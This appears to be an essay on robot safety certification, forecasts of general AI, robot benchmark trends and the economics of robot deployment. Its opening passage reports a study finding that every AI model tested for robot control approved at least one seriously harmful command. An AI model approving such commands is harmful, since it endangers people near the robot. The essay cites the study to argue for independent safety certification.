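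The traditional way to make a robot safe is to limit the machine itself, with fences, emergency stops and caps on speed and force. These limits work whatever the model outputs, so they are much easier to defend in a safety case. They would keep an arm from crushing someone's hand, but not from handing a toddler a knife while staying within the speed and force caps. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, researchers there and at Carnegie Mellon found in 2025 that every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. They called for independent certification like that in aviation or medicine.

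Certifiers would then have to decide how much evidence is enough. To be 95% sure that a robot hands a toddler something dangerous less than once in a million opportunities, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure, each with a toddler within reach. Nobody could run these with real children. Simulating them would cost about $6 million, at the roughly $2 that GPT-6 Astra needed for a short task on EBench. A large company could afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new model, which makes switching to a better model on the day it comes out less appealing. The trials would also be useful evidence only to the extent that the simulated toddlers behave like real ones.

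## What this implies for forecasts of general AI

Forecasts made in late 2026 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) range from 2027 to 2040. People disagree about how fast AI will improve and about whether AGI includes physical work or only thinking.

### Whether physical work counts

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), he proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model with no body could pass this test. It is less clear whether his definition covers tying a shoelace, since controlling a hand depends heavily on the brain.

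His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar, which he calls "Minimal AGI": an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, so it needs neither Einstein's talent nor a body. In November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This does not exclude physical work, so whether a system without a body could qualify depends heavily on how much of the economy is physical. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates this for about 900 American occupations. It puts physical tasks at 46% of working time, according to 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. A system without a body could therefore do at most 54% of the work by hours, and would have to outperform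 people at about 93% of non-physical work to cover more than half of the total. That threshold would be lower if work were measured by wages, because physical jobs tend to pay less.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, forecasts full automation, which includes all physical work. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human expert. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree mainly about whether AI systems that do AI research will improve themselves very quickly without much more computing power. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely in the next three years, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

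| Forecast | Is physical work required? | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | No | 2027 |
| Legg, Minimal AGI | No | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | No | September 2027 (median) |
| Hassabis, AGI | No | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Yes, one model car | November 2030 (median) |
| Erdil, full automation | Yes, all of it | 2040 (median) |

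### Two questions about general AI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can pass an easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns using common sense, do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn an old Atari game. According to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that different models had already met every criterion except the Atari game.

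The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also asks for a single system. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, runs a copy with the same four criteria:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware
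- answer at least 90% of a large set of exam questions correctly, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

Subtracting one median from the other gives a rough estimate of how much longer forecasters expect physical tasks to take.

| When forecasters gave the medians | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years 4 months |
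| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap shrank by two and a half years after October 2025, but this only returned it to about where it was the winter before. Much of the movement could therefore be noise rather than a response to better robots. The latest medians also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

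The three-year gap reflects more than the model car requirement. The two-hour Turing test is much harder than the one in the weaker question, which would make the gap overstate the delay from the physical task. Forecasters may also expect the Atari criterion to go unmet for a while simply because few labs care about it, which would make the gap understate that delay.

The forecasts are also not fully consistent. Forecasters on a related question expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger question, which requires building a model car. A superintelligence that can't yet build a model car is possible, but the two groups of forecasters may disagree, since only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger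 one. Manifold's copy of the question gives an average date of 2036, although very late predictions affect an average more than a median.

The model-car criterion is also a poor stand-in for physical work, because a single successful demonstration satisfies it. A robot that completed only one kit in 150 attempts would be useless in a factory, but a lab could meet the criterion by filming that one success.

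### The argument that robots lag

Some people take slow progress in robotics as a reason to expect AGI later. Their argument has four steps.

1. A general intelligence can learn any kind of task that people can learn, including physical ones.
2. Today's AI cannot do most everyday physical jobs.
3. This is because the models lack something, not because robots have bad bodies.
4. Today's models are therefore not general, and AGI is further off than their results in mathematics and coding suggest.

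Whether premise 1 holds depends on the definition of general intelligence. A physicist who is paralysed from the neck down has general intelligence, and under Hassabis's or Legg's definition so could a model that never moves anything. But the premise can also be read as a claim about learning rather than bodies. People can learn to load a dishwasher in minutes, and a model that needs thousands of hours of recordings to do the same might also be slow to learn an unfamiliar office job. This version is harder to dismiss, but recent robot models weaken it. Generalist's GEN-1.5 completed short tasks 59% of the time after one demonstration.

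Premise 2 has good support. Newman writes that nearly all visible AI progress is in work that can be done inside a computer, and The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that robots struggle with tasks as simple as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Both claims are compatible with Anthropic's finding that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks, because that study counts purpose-built machines, and most of those tasks are possible only in limited settings, such as an assembly line arranged for the robot.

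The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defends something close to premise 3 in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She leans towards thinking that humanoids are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Teleoperation gives some evidence for her view. If a person can fold a shirt by steering a robot, the robot's body is good enough for folding shirts, so its policy or its sensors must be what stops it from folding them alone.

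A model can fail at a physical task for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra let an egg burn partly because it took too long to compute, and a faster chip could have helped without making it smarter. In tasks that depend on touch, the problem may be the robot's body, because most robot hands sense far less than human hands. So premise 3 is true of some tasks, but the missing ability is often speed or precision rather than the reasoning that most AGI forecasts are about.

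Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for someone who already expected robots to lag. They should move their forecast later only if robots do worse than they expected, and in the autumn of 2026 robots did better than most people expected.

### The argument that general models now lead

The opposite argument uses the autumn's results to shorten forecasts for physical work.

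1. General models lead robot benchmarks.
2. Nobody built these models for robots.
3. General ability therefore spreads to physical tasks, and will keep spreading as models improve.
4. Robots will do physical work sooner than the past pace of robotics suggests.

Premise 1 is true on Playground's index, where language models hold the top two places. Nine of the index's top ten policies came out in the three months to late November. Precision, on which Astra did badly in September, has also improved. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but then found that the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months.

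Premise 2 is fairly safe for GPT-6 Astra but uncertain for the November models, which their makers may have trained on robot tasks. If they did, that matters less for the conclusion than it might seem, because it is also a reason to expect faster progress. But it makes extrapolating riskier, because a lab new to robotics may be making easy gains that soon run out.

Premise 3 is only partly right. General ability has clearly transferred to recognising objects, planning and locating things in space, but much less to reacting quickly and coordinating fingers.

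The conclusion is too broad, because a robot that can do a job in a test may still be too expensive or unreliable for anyone to use. The evidence gives good reason to expect first demonstrations, including the model car, sooner, but weaker reason to expect robots to take over much physical work soon. ameliakmichael warned that a frontier model could suddenly leave the robotics trend behind, which has happened on benchmarks but not yet in jobs. Erdil similarly expects AI to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, 13 years before his median date for full automation.

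### Nine in ten within a year

Under Playground's faster projection, the best system goes from completing one in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks to about nine in ten within a year. Under its slower projection, the system completes only about a quarter.

Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% in a year increases the odds of success 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which means they double about every eight weeks. Results on XDOF's real-robot tasks provide some independent support for that pace. The odds of success for OpenAI's models on those tasks doubled every six or seven weeks between September and November.

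But Playground is using 12 weeks of data to predict the next 52, and most of the rise came from the two November models. If its data had ended just before those models, the leader's odds in the index would have been doubling about every three months instead of every five weeks. At that pace, interpolating between Playground's two projections gives a success rate of about 40% after a year. The estimate therefore ranges from a quarter to nine tenths, depending on which weeks are counted.

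The projection also assumes that the remaining failures are no harder to fix than earlier ones, which is doubtful if many of them depend on touch or fast reactions. The projection leaves out the price of the robot, wear on its parts and the person standing by with an emergency stop. A robot that finishes nine benchmark tasks in ten would still fail far too often for most factories.

Predictions about robots have usually been too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2007 Bill Gates wrote in Scientific American of "a robot in every home", but most home robots are still vacuum cleaners. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. In 2024 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more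 than 1,000 humanoid robots working in its factories in 2025, but in January 2026 he conceded that they were not yet doing a significant amount of useful work there.

The same experts were much better at predicting AI in general. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a survey's 32 AI milestones and judged the overall timing "just right". More recent forecasts have usually underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated it the most. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Readers who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

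Whether to believe Playground's projection depends on whether progress on a robot benchmark is more like progress in AI or progress in household robots. I would treat it as more like AI, since it mainly requires a better model, and a large jump in scores within a year seems quite possible. Most of the failed predictions about household robots went wrong later, between a demonstration and a cheap, reliable product, a stage the projection does not cover.

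### Cost, factories and growth

Anthropic finds that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. It projects that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, which 최 gives as about 3% a year. Welding shows why the share is so small. Robots can weld, but automating the surrounding work too, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders to inspect them, would cost about five times as much as paying a person.

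The 40-year figure depends heavily on the 3% rate. Prices that fall 3% a year for 40 years end up about 70% lower, but at 20% a year they would get there in five to six years. The faster rate is plausible, since Chinese makers of four-legged robots already undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Better models could also cut costs without cheaper hardware, by making robots faster or reducing the number of people who supervise them.

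Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Over the past 50 years, about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach each year. At that rate, halving the work they still can't do would take about 34 years. Most of those 50 years came before foundation models, so a forecaster who accepts the argument from the benchmarks should expect a faster pace. Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expects physical AI to spread task by task, which fits the large differences in cost between jobs.

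Even a good, cheap robot would take years to build in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. That supply caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible.

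Ten million humanoid robots, each working three shifts a day at a person's speed, would do the work of 30 million people, less than 1% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a far higher figure, about a billion robots a year in perhaps under five years, by assuming that car factories switch to making robots. It converts the factories' output by weight, at about 80 kilograms per robot, and notes that a part such as a sensor could become the bottleneck. Reducers seem likely to be such a part. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six planetary reducers, so a billion robots a year would need six billion, about 2,000 times current world production.

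In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15%, and they point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

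A simple calculation, separate from theirs, shows how much physical work could limit growth. Suppose AI did all the non-physical work in the United States for almost nothing, and everyone moved into the remaining 46% of work, which is physical. If people kept buying the same mix of goods and services, output could rise at most 1/0.46 times, or about 2.2-fold, which adds about 5% a year over 15 years. If robots also did everything Anthropic thinks they can do, only the 20% of work exposed to neither robots nor language models would remain. Output could then rise up to fivefold, which adds about 11% a year over 15 years.

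AI could also raise that first limit without any robots, by making people better at physical work. An AI might talk an untrained person through repairing a boiler. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI directing human workers as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion. Fully automated robot factories follow, and Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. It expects this expansion to start later than the rapid growth in AI's own abilities and to be slower at first.
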